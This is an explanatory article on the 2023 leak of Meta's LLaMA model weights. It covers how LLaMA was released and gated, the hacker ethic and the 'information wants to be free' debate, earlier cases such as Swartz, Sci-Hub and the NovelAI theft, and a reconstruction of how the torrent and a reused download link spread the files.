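# The 2023 LLaMA Weight Leak and the Hacker-Ethic Case for Freeing AI Models

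## What model weights are and how Meta first shared LLaMA

LLaMA is a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023 and shared only with researchers whose applications it approved. In early March, someone posted the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) as a torrent. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the files to each other, so shutting off one server doesn't stop the copying. Meta never got the copies back, and people still argue over whether anyone may "free" a model by making its weights available against the wishes of whoever holds them.

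### Weights, code and access

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Engineers choose the function's general structure, and training sets the numbers in it. A training program runs real text through the function, compares its prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts every number slightly to make that token more likely. The weights are the values of these numbers when training ends, after a very large number of such steps. They are stored in a file as long arrays of decimals, which don't read like a program.

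The source code is separate from the weights and much smaller. People write it and can read it, and it differs little from one model to the next. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models, describes three main changes to the transformer, the standard design for language models, all taken from earlier models. Someone with only the code could build an untrained LLaMA but would then have to train it. Training the largest version took Meta about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. A commenter in *Meta open sources LMs competitive with Chinchilla, PaLM*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, estimated the cost at two to four million dollars, assuming two to four dollars per chip-hour. The whole project used about six times as much electricity as that run. Copying the trained weights is much easier. At two bytes per weight,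 the largest model fills about 130 gigabytes and the smallest about 13, so downloading either takes a night at most on a decent connection.

Most people never handle weights. They type into a website or app, which sends their text to the company's computers and returns only the answer. The company can log what people ask, refuse some requests, replace the model with a corrected one overnight, or close an account, but only while the weights stay on its computers. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, points out that developers who publish weights can no longer see what users do with them, moderate that use or withdraw access. Developers can ask a download site such as Hugging Face, a large public library of models, to take the files down, but people who already have the files can share them in other ways. Developers can also publish a better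 version, but they can't replace the copies people already have.

NTIA acknowledges that a model kept on its developer's servers is not completely secure, since users can get around its safeguards with cleverly worded requests and some companies let customers retrain a model remotely. But the company can respond to what it finds. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) called the release of weights "effectively irreversible" and noted that anyone who has downloaded them can undo the developer's safety training at fairly low cost. CNAS worried in particular about capabilities discovered only after release, when someone invents a new technique for drawing them out. Its argument concerns deliberate releases, but it applies equally to leaks, because a copy works the same however its holder got it.

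### The models Meta announced

LLaMA came in four sizes, with 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion weights, which Meta rounded to 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B. Meta trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens of text and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Two thirds of the text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest from sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and collections of books.

All four were base models, meaning that Meta had trained them only to continue text. A base model given a question may answer it or may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Meta also had not trained the models to refuse harmful requests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to catch common falsehoods, the largest model answered truthfully 57% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI had described in 2020. Touvron and colleagues still called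 LLaMA's rate low and warned that the model would probably make things up.

Touvron and colleagues also briefly fine-tuned the 65B model, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. They used instructions paired with good responses, a method called instruction tuning. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. They said this was not the focus of their work, but it looks more important in hindsight because it was published evidence that anyone with the weights could noticeably improve the model with very little extra training.

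### Why a small model trained for longer was cheap to run

In 2022, researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann worked out how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing power for training. They concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. For a model with 10 billion weights, they recommended about 200 billion tokens. Touvron and colleagues objected that this counts only the computing power used for training. If many people use a model, running it over its lifetime can take more computing power than training it did.

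By a common rule of thumb, training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and producing each token afterwards takes about 2*N*. A developer can therefore train a small model on far more text than Hoffmann's recipe recommends without increasing the computation needed to run it. Training Hoffmann's 10-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Training the smallest LLaMA on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²², more than three times as many, but the model then needs about a third fewer operations to produce each token. The extra training is useful only if the small model keeps learning from the added text, and Touvron and colleagues found that the 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

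Size also decides what hardware a model needs, because the weights have to fit in memory. At two bytes each, GPT-3's weights would take up 350 gigabytes, far more than any single chip then held. The 13B LLaMA needs 26 gigabytes, and according to the paper it ran on a single V100, an older data-centre chip. Meta's sample code, however, ran the 13B model across two chips by default and the 65B model across eight, according to the instructions in *LLaMA*, a copy of the original code repository. In February 2023, LLaMA was cheap enough for a university laboratory to run. People outside Meta got it running on laptops a little later.

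### How it compared with GPT-3

The claim that drew most attention was that the 13B model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the weights. These are the percentages of correct answers that Touvron and colleagues give for ten of the tests, in order of LLaMA's lead:

| Test | LLaMA-13B | GPT-3 (175B) |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 78.1 | 60.5 |
| ARC, easy set (school science) | 74.8 | 68.8 |
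| RACE, middle school (reading comprehension) | 61.6 | 58.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 46.9 | 43.9 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 73.0 | 70.2 |
| RACE, high school | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC, challenge set | 52.7 | 51.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical know-how) | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| OpenBookQA (applying basic science facts) | 56.4 | 57.6 |

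The claim holds up, with some qualifications. The gaps are small except on BoolQ and the easy science questions, and GPT-3 stayed ahead on two tests. The GPT-3 figures came from other groups' publications, so the two models may not have been tested under identical conditions. GPT-3 was also almost three years old. A later OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, scored 77.4% on MMLU, and even the fine-tuned 65B LLaMA scored well below that. Some press coverage blurred the distinction between GPT-3 and later OpenAI models. BigDATAwire (2023) described LLaMA as ten times smaller than ChatGPT, but the paper's comparison was with GPT-3.

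Touvron and colleagues compared the 65B model with two stronger models, Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, and Chinchilla, the 70-billion model that Hoffmann's group had built at DeepMind. It matched or beat both on most of the common-sense tests but scored lower than both on MMLU, with 63.4% against 69.3% for PaLM and 67.5% for Chinchilla. Touvron and colleagues suspected that they had used too few books. LLaMA was still worth having because outsiders could get neither PaLM nor Chinchilla, and Touvron and colleagues considered the models that were available, such as Meta's own earlier OPT, not competitive with Chinchilla or even with a much smaller PaLM. On LessWrong, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that LLaMA would disappoint in practice, and a commenter defended the guess by recalling that OPT had also looked good on benchmarks but turned out much worse than GPT-3.

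That was the position in early 2023, but models have improved greatly since then. In December 2026, *LLaMA-13B*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's model database, ranked the model 232nd of 248, with 86 points on an index where the best model had 173.

### The terms of release

Meta announced in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it was "publicly releasing" the models, but it restricted access to the weights. It put the inference code, which loads the weights and produces text, on GitHub under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3). This licence lets anyone use, change and share a program provided that they pass on the same freedoms with it. The weights had a gated release, meaning that Meta would share them only with applicants it approved. Applications were open to academic researchers and to people at government, civil-society and academic organisations and industry research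 laboratories, and Meta would decide case by case.

Applicants filled in a Google form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed them a signed link, which is a web address with an access key built in. They pasted the link into a short script that downloaded the complete weights to their machine. After that, Meta had no technical control over the weights and relied on the licence.

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* let recipients use the material "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". They could not transfer or sublicense this permission. Meta could revoke it at any time, and any breach ended it automatically. Recipients also agreed not to use LLaMA, anything they built from it, or any data it produced for commercial products, military work, surveillance or biometric processing.

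The licence agreement's wording suits ordinary software better than a model. It defines the material it covers as computer programs, algorithms, source code, object code and software, and doesn't mention weights. It also allows a recipient to "distribute" the material for non-commercial research, as long as the licence is attached to each copy. This seems inconsistent with Meta's intention to vet every recipient, and the text leaves it unclear whether an approved researcher could have given a copy to a colleague.

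Meta's own staff added to the confusion. Guillaume Lample, who co-wrote the paper, tweeted on launch day that the weights were "open and available". Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023) reproduced the tweet under a headline about researchers being able to apply for access. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the company was releasing all the models to the research community under GPLv3, which was true only of the code. Commenters on LessWrong caught the mistake and pointed to the model card, the fact sheet that accompanies a model, where Meta listed the licence as a "Non-commercial bespoke license". The term "open weights" usually refers to weights that the developer itself offers for public download. LLaMA's were withheld weights, which the holder keeps private or gives only to chosen recipients.

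### Galactica and Meta's caution

Meta had been less careful three months earlier, in November 2022, when it released Galactica, a language model trained on material that included 48 million scientific papers, with a public demo. The company advertised that it could summarise the literature, solve mathematical problems and write scientific code. Users soon found that it also produced confident nonsense. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, recounts that it cited papers that did not exist, on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later with much the same weakness and became one of the fastest-growing services ever.

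Ross Taylor, who worked on Galactica, later said in an account republished by the programmer Simon Willison (2023) that an overstretched team of eight had given the public access to a base model "without checks", partly to learn what scientists would ask it. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, thought the company had misjudged what people would expect of a research project. "If I was to do it today, we would just manage the release," she said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*.

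When asked why researchers had to fill in a form to get LLaMA, LeCun replied more bluntly that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face" and said it would "destroy the fabric of society".

His explanation fits the timing and tone of the period, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The uproar over Galactica was about a demo website, and when Meta paused the demo, it said the models remained available to researchers, according to a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. With LLaMA, the company offered no public demo and restricted the weights instead, and its announcement gave preventing misuse as one reason for the licence. There was also resistance inside the company. The New York Times (2023) reported, citing five people familiar with the discussion, that LeCun's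 scientists in Paris wanted to openly release a nearly finished model called Genesis, and that Meta's legal and policy teams pushed back in early 2023, reminding chief executive Mark Zuckerberg of the years of anger over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook. Genesis was very probably LLaMA or a closely related model. If so, the application form was a compromise between researchers who wanted an open release and lawyers who would have preferred to keep the model inside the company.

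## The hacker ethic and "information wants to be free", 1984 to 2022

The belief that nobody should restrict something like LLaMA to approved applicants is much older than language models. It goes back to programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1960, who shared their programs and ignored most rules about who could use the machines. In 1984 the journalist Steven Levy named their values the hacker ethic, and a remark at a conference about his book became the slogan "information wants to be free". Later activists used similar ideas to defend copying work that other people controlled, and by 2022 people were copying AI models too.

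### Levy's six tenets

Levy's book, *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, begins with students who gathered in the late 1950s around the TX-0, an MIT computer that almost anyone could wander in and use. "Hacker" then meant an obsessive and inventive programmer, not a burglar. The hackers never wrote their principles down, so Levy did it for them:

1. Access to computers, and to anything else that might teach people how the world works, should be "unlimited and total".
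2. "All information should be free."
3. Mistrust authority and promote decentralisation.
4. Judge hackers by how well they hack, whatever their qualifications, age, race or rank.
5. Programming can be an art, and a program can be beautiful.
6. Computers can improve people's lives.

The belief in free information had a practical basis. The TX-0 came with almost no software, so the hackers wrote their own tools and kept them in a drawer by the console. Anyone could take out a program, use it and improve it, so nobody had to write the same program twice. Other hackers improved the early computer game Spacewar this way after Steve Russell left its code in the drawer in the early 1960s. Levy later pointed out that Russell gave up nothing by sharing it, because only about fifty computers that could run it were ever built.

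Many of the hackers belonged to MIT's Tech Model Railroad Club, which needed relays and diodes for its train layout. Levy writes that some members went after dark into the places where MIT kept such parts and took them. They called this the Midnight Requisitioning Committee. Levy says they were scrupulously honest about other things but didn't think of this as stealing, which he calls "a willful blindness". Taking what someone else had locked away was therefore part of the ethic from the start, although the programs in the drawer were the hackers' own work.

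Communications of the ACM's *When Hackers Were Heroes*, a column on computing history, makes a similar distinction. The MIT hackers got past locked doors and appropriated tools, but they did not go after proprietary data. The column also points out that the US government had bought the TX-0 for military work and that the Department of Defense funded the AI laboratory where the hackers spent the later 1960s. Public money had already paid for the computers, which made it easier to treat software as free.

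### What Stewart Brand said

Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, read Levy's book and helped organise the first Hackers Conference in November 1984. About 125 programmers met at a former army camp near San Francisco. Newspapers had begun using "hacker" for people who broke into computers, and the conference helped improve the word's reputation. Turner, a scholar who studied the event, argues that this took "face-to-face ideological work".

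*How the Information Economy Is Being Created and Shaped* (Brand, 1985) presents a lightly edited transcript of the session on the hacker ethic. Two programmers, Bob Wallace and Andrew Fluegelman, said they encouraged people to copy their programs and asked users to pay if they liked them. Wallace expected to gross about $225,000 that year. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak then complained about companies that decide not to sell a product but won't let the engineer have it either. "That's a hiding of information, and that is wrong," he said.

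Brand replied that the group was dealing with a paradox. He said "information wants to be expensive" because learning the right thing at the right moment can change someone's life, but "information wants to be free" because distributing it kept getting cheaper. "So you have these two fighting against each other," he said. Wozniak answered that information should be free "but your time should not".

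Even the transcript leaves out Brand's hedges. Gans checked a video of the exchange for *Information Wants to be Free* and found that Brand had said information "sort of wants to be expensive" and "almost wants to be free". Thirty years later, Brand told Levy that he had been riffing on the tenet in Levy's book (Levy, 2014, *"Hackers" and "Information Wants to Be Free"*).

Brand kept both halves of the remark whenever he returned to the subject. His Long Now Foundation piece, *The history of "information wants to be free"*, reprints a passage from his 1987 book *The Media Lab*, in which he predicted that each round of new devices would make the tension worse and prolong the arguments over price, copyright and "the moral rightness of casual distribution". Most people repeated only the half they liked. By 1997 a writer in *Wired* was calling the phrase the digital community's "single dominant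 ethic". Siklos (2009), in *Information wants to be free … and expensive*, reported that people in media and technology cited it almost daily to justify copying someone else's content. Brand told him that people often misinterpreted it.

The hackers at the conference also disagreed with one another. Mark Miller, who was working on an early plan for a worldwide database, resented the suggestion that hackers opposed intellectual property. Robert Woodhead gave away the tools he had written but not his game *Wizardry*, because "that's my soul in that product". Bill Atkinson would have loved to share the algorithms behind the Macintosh's graphics, but he didn't want IBM to have them. Brian Harvey, by contrast, thought it would be wrong to treat his version of the programming language Logo as his alone. He had written about 90% of it, but he had started from other people's structure, tools and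 ideas. Richard Greenblatt, one of the MIT hackers in Levy's book, looked for a compromise in which authors would make their source code available and collect royalties that shrank each year.

Richard Stallman, who later founded the Free Software Foundation, came closest to defending people who take what others withhold. He said that a hacker who sees no good reason to stay off a computer tends to treat the bureaucracy in his way "as a challenge rather than as an authority that he must respect". He was describing how hackers behave more than arguing that they are right. Wozniak, who complained about shelved products, wanted the company to sign the product over to its engineer with a "legal release". He did not suggest that the engineer should take it without permission.

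### A prediction, a moral claim and a political claim

People who repeat the slogan can mean different things by it. Brand was mainly predicting that information would become harder to contain as copying got cheaper. Fluegelman had reached the same conclusion from experience. He gave his program away partly because he expected "some kid in San Diego" to defeat any copy protection within a day. Model weights fit both halves of Brand's paradox unusually well because they are expensive to produce and cheap to copy. But the fact that people will probably copy something is not a reason to think they should.

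Levy's tenet is a moral claim, because it says information "should" be free where Brand's remark says it "wants" to be. The MIT argument for the tenet was that people can't fix or improve what they can't see, and that everyone gains when the best version of a program is available to all. This is a good argument for sharing programs in the drawer by the console. But Levy notes that people sometimes held the belief "unconditionally", and it is harder to defend in that form. He traces it to the way a computer works, since the machine would fail if its parts couldn't get information from one another. The analogy is weak, because people don't all serve one purpose as the parts of a computer do. Bruce Baumgart, an early hacker at Stanford's AI laboratory, reminded the conference that "there was anarchy" on bad nights there, when someone trying to finish a paper would find that somebody else was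 altering the text editor.

The political version of the argument is about who controls access. Levy's hackers thought bureaucracies used arbitrary rules to consolidate power, and IBM was their prime example. Most people who wanted to use an IBM machine had to hand their punched cards to an operator and wait for the results. The hackers called these operators priests. An application form for a language model is open to the same objection, even if applying is free and the company approves most applicants, because the company still chooses who gets access.

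Distrust of power does not always favour openness, though. Doug Carlston, who ran a games publisher, told the conference that Japan's trade ministry had wanted to force software owners to license their software to anyone who needed it, or lose their copyright. He believed the aim was to strip other countries of their lead. He thought the people who made a product should decide whether to sell it or give it away.

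The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow thought that the slogan hid these differences and wanted to retire it. "Information is an abstraction, and it doesn't 'want' anything," wrote Doctorow (2014) in *Information Doesn't Want to Be Free*, arguing that people are the ones who want to be free. He still opposed strict copyright. In tweets that opensource.com collected in *Cory Doctorow says "information wants to be free" slogan is "lazy, stupid shorthand"*, he argued that campaigners against it want the right to quote because all discourse depends on quotation, and the right to build on earlier work because all creativity starts that way. According to a New Statesman review, one of the book's main arguments is that enforcing copyright takes the same infrastructure as censorship. Doctorow's correction is useful because it requires anyone who wants to release a file to explain which people will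 be freer as a result, and whether anyone else will be worse off.

### From sharing one's own work to releasing other people's

On 8 January 1986, shortly after his arrest, a young hacker who called himself The Mentor wrote *The Conscience of a Hacker* (The Mentor, 1986), a short essay for the online magazine *Phrack*. Schneier (2026), in *1980s Hacker Manifesto*, gives his real name as Loyd Blankenship. The Mentor wrote as a bored, clever teenager who has found in computers something that treats him fairly. He justified using systems without permission on grounds of curiosity ("We explore... and you call us criminals") and price, since the service hackers used without paying "could be dirt-cheap if it wasn't run by profiteering gluttons". He added that people who built atomic bombs and waged wars were in no position to call hackers criminals.

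Blankenship was defending access for people like himself. Neither of his reasons would justify publishing what a hacker found, because hackers can satisfy their curiosity without giving anyone else a copy.

In July 2008, *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto* (Swartz, 2008) called on readers to "download scientific journals and upload them to file sharing networks". The text is signed by Aaron Swartz, a programmer who as a teenager had helped build some of the web's basic technology for sharing information. However, Carrigan (2016), in a piece of the same title, mentions that the editor of Swartz's collected writings considered the attribution contentious.

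The manifesto argues that information is power and that a few companies have locked up the world's scientific heritage. Academics have to pay publishers to read their colleagues' work, and people in poor countries often can't read it at all. Open-access campaigns are worthwhile, it says, but mostly help with future papers, so students, librarians and scientists who already have access have a duty to share it. It holds that sharing knowledge is nothing like plundering a ship, though people call it stealing or piracy, and that breaking the laws against it is civil disobedience because those laws are unjust. The argument is strongest for journal articles, because publishers rarely pay the scientists who write them, and those scientists usually want as many readers as possible. But the manifesto also urges people to buy "secret databases" and put them on the web.

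Two years later Swartz began downloading articles in bulk from JSTOR, a nonprofit digital library of academic journals, through MIT's network. MIT's *Report to the President*, a 2013 review led by the computer scientist Hal Abelson, describes what happened. On the first night, 25 September 2010, his script fetched more than 450,000 articles in eleven hours, skipping the step where users accept JSTOR's terms. When MIT blocked his laptop, he changed its network address. On 9 October his requests caused a chain of failures that brought down several JSTOR servers, and JSTOR cut off all of MIT for three days. He then slowed the downloads, and JSTOR took about a month to notice them. In January 2011 MIT staff found the laptop under a cardboard box in a basement wiring closet, and police arrested him two days later. He had downloaded about 4.8 million articles, or 80% of JSTOR's database.

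Federal prosecutors charged Swartz with four felonies in July 2011 and raised this to thirteen in September 2012. MIT News' *FAQ on report to President Reif regarding MIT and Aaron Swartz* describes several possible plea deals. Some would have capped the required jail time at between three and six months, but none guaranteed that he would avoid jail. He killed himself on 11 January 2013, aged 26, three months before his trial was due to start. Abelson's panel criticised MIT for staying neutral and called the prosecution "overtly aggressive". It described the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law behind most of the charges, as "poorly drafted and questionable".

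Swartz never released the articles. He returned his copies to JSTOR, which chose not to sue him. Prosecutors alleged that he had meant to put the articles on file-sharing sites, but he never publicly explained his purpose. The manifesto had urged people to "come into the light", as civil disobedience usually requires, but Swartz registered his laptop under the name Gary Host.

Greg Maxwell, a technologist from Virginia, did act openly. Days after the first indictment, he released 18,592 papers from JSTOR, totaling 32 gigabytes, under his own name, according to *Guerilla activist releases 18000 scientific papers*, a copy of a *Technology Review* report. His justification was also narrower. The papers were published in a Royal Society journal before 1923, so they were out of copyright in the United States, and he argued that nobody had the right to charge for them.

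Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan, carried out the manifesto's programme on the largest scale. She started Sci-Hub in 2011. When a reader asked for a paper, the site fetched it from the publisher with a university's login and kept a copy for the next person. According to an encyclopedia entry on the *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*, the collection holds more than 74 million articles. The publisher Elsevier sued her in New York in 2015. In a letter to the judge, she wrote that as a student she had needed far more papers than she could afford at around $30 each, and that Elsevier neither wrote the papers nor paid the people who did. Elsewhere she has appealed to the human right to share in scientific progress. The court awarded Elsevier $15 million in 2017, but she was outside its reach and the site stayed up.

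Blankenship, Swartz and Elbakyan all argued against owners who charged too much, and none of them had to answer an owner who said the material was dangerous.

### AI models before LLaMA

OpenAI gave that reason in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2. It published a small version with 124 million weights but held back the full 1.5-billion-weight model because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, while it and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse. All the releases were voluntary, including that of the full model in November, when OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

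Other people had tried to rebuild GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI had described how it worked but had not published its training data, so anyone rebuilding it had to collect similar text from the web and pay for the training. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own full-size version and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, and explained why in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He argued that GPT-2 might be harmless, but that someone would eventually build a model that was not, and researchers needed to get used to withholding models before then. His version had also turned out to be much weaker than the original.

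That August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-weight replica that performed about as well as GPT-2. Training it used around $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that many other people could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained language models in the style of GPT-3 and had published one with 20 billion weights by February 2022.

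These were independent rebuilds that took nothing from OpenAI. They still made its decision to withhold GPT-2 less effective, so they count against the view that the only way to open up a model is to take it. But rebuilding is slower and more expensive than copying, and the cost rises with the size of the model. It also doesn't reproduce the original's exact behavior, as a leaked copy does.

In August 2022 Stability AI went further than OpenAI had with GPT-2 by publishing an up-to-date model immediately. The model, Stable Diffusion, makes pictures from written descriptions and came out of research at the University of Munich and the company Runway. At the time, OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, had a waiting list. Stable Diffusion ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and its licence allowed commercial use but banned a list of harmful uses. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, presented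 the release as a matter of trusting the public and keeping the technology out of a few companies' control, which is close to Levy's tenet about decentralisation.

This too was a voluntary release, but the weights leaked first. Stability AI had offered them to researchers who applied, and someone posted a copy on the message board 4chan before the public launch on 22 August. The leak came about six months before LLaMA's and made little difference because the company was about to publish the weights anyway. In October, two of the companies behind the model disagreed about who was entitled to release it. Runway published a newer version, and Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property, but soon withdrew the request.

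NovelAI's image model was stolen. The company sold subscriptions to a story-writing service, and on 3 October 2022 it added an image generator that specialised in anime. Three days later an intruder got into its private code repositories. A torrent of the company's source code and model weights soon appeared on 4chan, and within days people were running the stolen model on their own computers with free software written for Stable Diffusion. Hobbyists later merged its weights with those of other models, so many later models contained parts of it. NovelAI stayed in business and kept developing new models.

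The anonymous thief had a weaker case than Swartz or Elbakyan. NovelAI was a small company selling a product it had just finished, and anyone who wanted anime pictures could already make them with Stable Diffusion, though not as well. But NovelAI's own claim to the model was open to question, because it had built the generator by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, which others had given away, on pictures from Danbooru, a site where users repost artists' illustrations, often without permission. In 1984 Harvey had made the same point about his version of Logo, that it built on other people's work, but he was talking about his own work and had drawn the conclusion himself.

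## How the LLaMA weights leaked, March 2023

Someone downloaded the LLaMA weights with access that Meta had granted, and the files then became available to everyone else. The leak did not involve a break-in like the one at NovelAI five months earlier. The main events took place from 3 to 5 March 2023. They are unusually easy to reconstruct because one of the people who spread the files explained at length what he had done.

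### The torrent and the GitHub request

On Friday 3 March, a week after Meta's announcement, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan's technology board, in a running thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the leak to that Friday. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, which has the most detail about the thread, puts the post at about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time. It was still Thursday in Europe and America then, so time zones can't explain the difference, and the magazine's date is probably a day early.

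The torrent almost certainly held all four model sizes, though the magazine reported that it held only the 7B and 65B models. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, was soon distributing the files himself. Writing as shawwn in *llama-dl*, the page for his download script, he put the four models at 235 gigabytes in total, which is what 117 billion weights should take up at two bytes each. He also estimated that the torrent would take about six hours to download at 11 megabytes a second, which implies roughly the same size. The 7B and 65B models alone would have taken less than four hours. However, several torrents were soon circulating, and the magazine may have been describing a different one.

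On the same day as the 4chan post, somebody opened a pull request on LLaMA's GitHub page. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's files, which anyone can submit and the owners can accept or ignore. This one would have added the torrent's magnet link, a short address that torrent software uses to find the files. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". Torrents do save a publisher bandwidth, but the request also included the link to Meta's Google form, and Analytics India Magazine took it as a dig at the application process.

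Anyone who opened the request could copy the magnet link, whether or not Meta accepted it, so Meta's own project page now showed visitors how to get the weights without applying. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* credited the request to the leaker, following a tweet by Amjad Masad, head of the coding company Replit. That may be right, but anyone who had read the 4chan thread could have written the request. It stayed up for days, and a reader commenting on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* wondered whether the leak was a publicity stunt. This seems unlikely, because Meta acted within hours against a faster way of getting the same files.

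### Presser's shortcut

Presser had helped start EleutherAI and compiled Books3, a large collection of books that Meta used to train LLaMA. The Verge interviewed him about the leak on 6 March, and he published the full transcript under his username, shawwn (2023).

To try LLaMA, shawwn started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the files that had already arrived. One was the script that approved applicants used to download the weights, and it still contained the personal link that Meta had emailed to the leaker. The link worked, and it fetched the files straight from Meta's servers at up to 220 megabytes a second. In an early version of his page, he reported that downloading all four models took 19 minutes.

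Presser put the link into a script that anyone could run and announced it on Twitter. By his account, Meta closed the link within two hours. He noted the closure on his page at 2:43 a.m. US Central time on 5 March.

By the time the link was closed, Presser and others had already downloaded the files. Passing them on could be expensive, because hosting companies usually charge for every gigabyte downloaded. Even at one cent a gigabyte, a thousand people downloading all four models would have cost him more than $2,000. But Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, charged nothing for downloads from its R2 storage service. Presser left the friends he was partying with, went down to his basement and copied everything to R2. By 3:58 his script was fetching the files from there.

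Downloading all four models by the new route took 98 minutes instead of about six hours, and it didn't require torrent software. Presser's announcement had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded LLaMA as a result. The torrent would have spread the weights without him, but his script was easier for Meta to act against because it was on GitHub, while no single company hosts a torrent. Meta later sent GitHub a takedown notice.

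Presser also helped change people's minds about LLaMA's quality. Early testers on Twitter had mostly found its output terrible, and he had been unimpressed himself when the second-largest model didn't seem able to identify Captain Picard. He came to blame Meta's sample code, especially the sampler, which picks each token from the model's probabilities. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one, so a lower temperature favours likely tokens more strongly. If the model gives one token ten times the probability of another, the sampler picks it about 18 times as often at Meta's default temperature of 0.8, and about 27 times as often at 0.7, which Presser preferred. He thought the lack of a repetition penalty, a rule that makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, was a worse problem. Without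 one, the model kept repeating itself.

After fixing the sampler, he judged LLaMA very close to GPT-3, largely because it got many details of Star Trek right. This was an enthusiast's test, and he hadn't measured how well the model wrote code. A Hacker News user he quoted on his page also got output as good as GPT-3's but recommended a fairly high temperature, so the repetition penalty probably mattered more than the temperature.

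Most people who heard about the leak still couldn't do much with the weights. One downloader, quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact*, needed about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory for the smallest model, more than most home computers have. The Hacker News user ran the 65B model on a single rented A100 chip for $1.50 an hour by using quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits (here, eight instead of sixteen).

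### Who leaked it, and who did what

Presser thought Meta could easily work out whose link was in the torrent, since it had presumably generated a different link for each approved applicant and kept a list. He doubted the rumour that an employee was responsible, because Meta sent this kind of link to outsiders.

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a "unique identifier code in the leaked model". Going by Presser's description, the identifying link was in the download script, not in the weights. Anyone could have deleted the link before sharing the script, whereas a hidden mark in the weights would have been much harder to notice and would have been copied along with the model.

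Even with a match, Meta would have learned only whose application had produced the link. The applicant might have used a false name, or given the files to a colleague who then posted them. Meta may not have checked applicants very closely. According to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak*, numerous Reddit users said Meta had granted access without asking much. Meta has never publicly named the leaker, and llamanon's identity and motives remain unknown.

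A leak was likely in any case, given how many people had the files. The New York Times put the number of outside researchers with access at 4,000 and reported more than 100,000 requests soon after the release. If each recipient independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of 4,000 would do it was 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. Meta may have approved fewer people by 3 March, but on the same assumption, the chance of a leak would have been about 50% with just 700 recipients.

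The people who spread LLaMA had different obligations to Meta. Whoever obtained the link had accepted Meta's terms to get the weights. If that person was llamanon, posting the weights on 4chan broke an agreement, although the licence's loose wording about distribution leaves a little room to dispute this. Presser got the files through someone else's link and described no agreement of his own with Meta. But he knew the link was private, conceded that using it might technically be illegal, and made the weights available again after Meta had cut off access.

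The downloaders copied files that were already public. Those who used the torrent also helped distribute them, perhaps without much thought, while those who used Presser's script only received them.

### How outsiders checked the files

Several researchers who had downloaded the torrent posted on 4chan told The Verge that it was legitimate. One of them, the machine-learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante, had compared the files with the official version and found that they matched.

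Presser's test was independent of this and easier for other people to repeat. A torrent includes hashes, which are short codes computed from each piece of the files, and changing a single byte changes the code. Presser downloaded the models from Meta's servers with the leaked link, then pointed a torrent program at the folder. The program checks every piece against the hashes and offers the files to other users only once they match. It began offering them immediately, so the torrent's files were identical to the ones Meta was sending out.

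The two checks together are also evidence against a hidden mark in the weights. Presser's test couldn't have revealed one, because he used the leaker's own link. But if Meta had marked each recipient's copy differently, Di Ferrante's official files should not have matched the leaked ones, assuming he compared them exactly.

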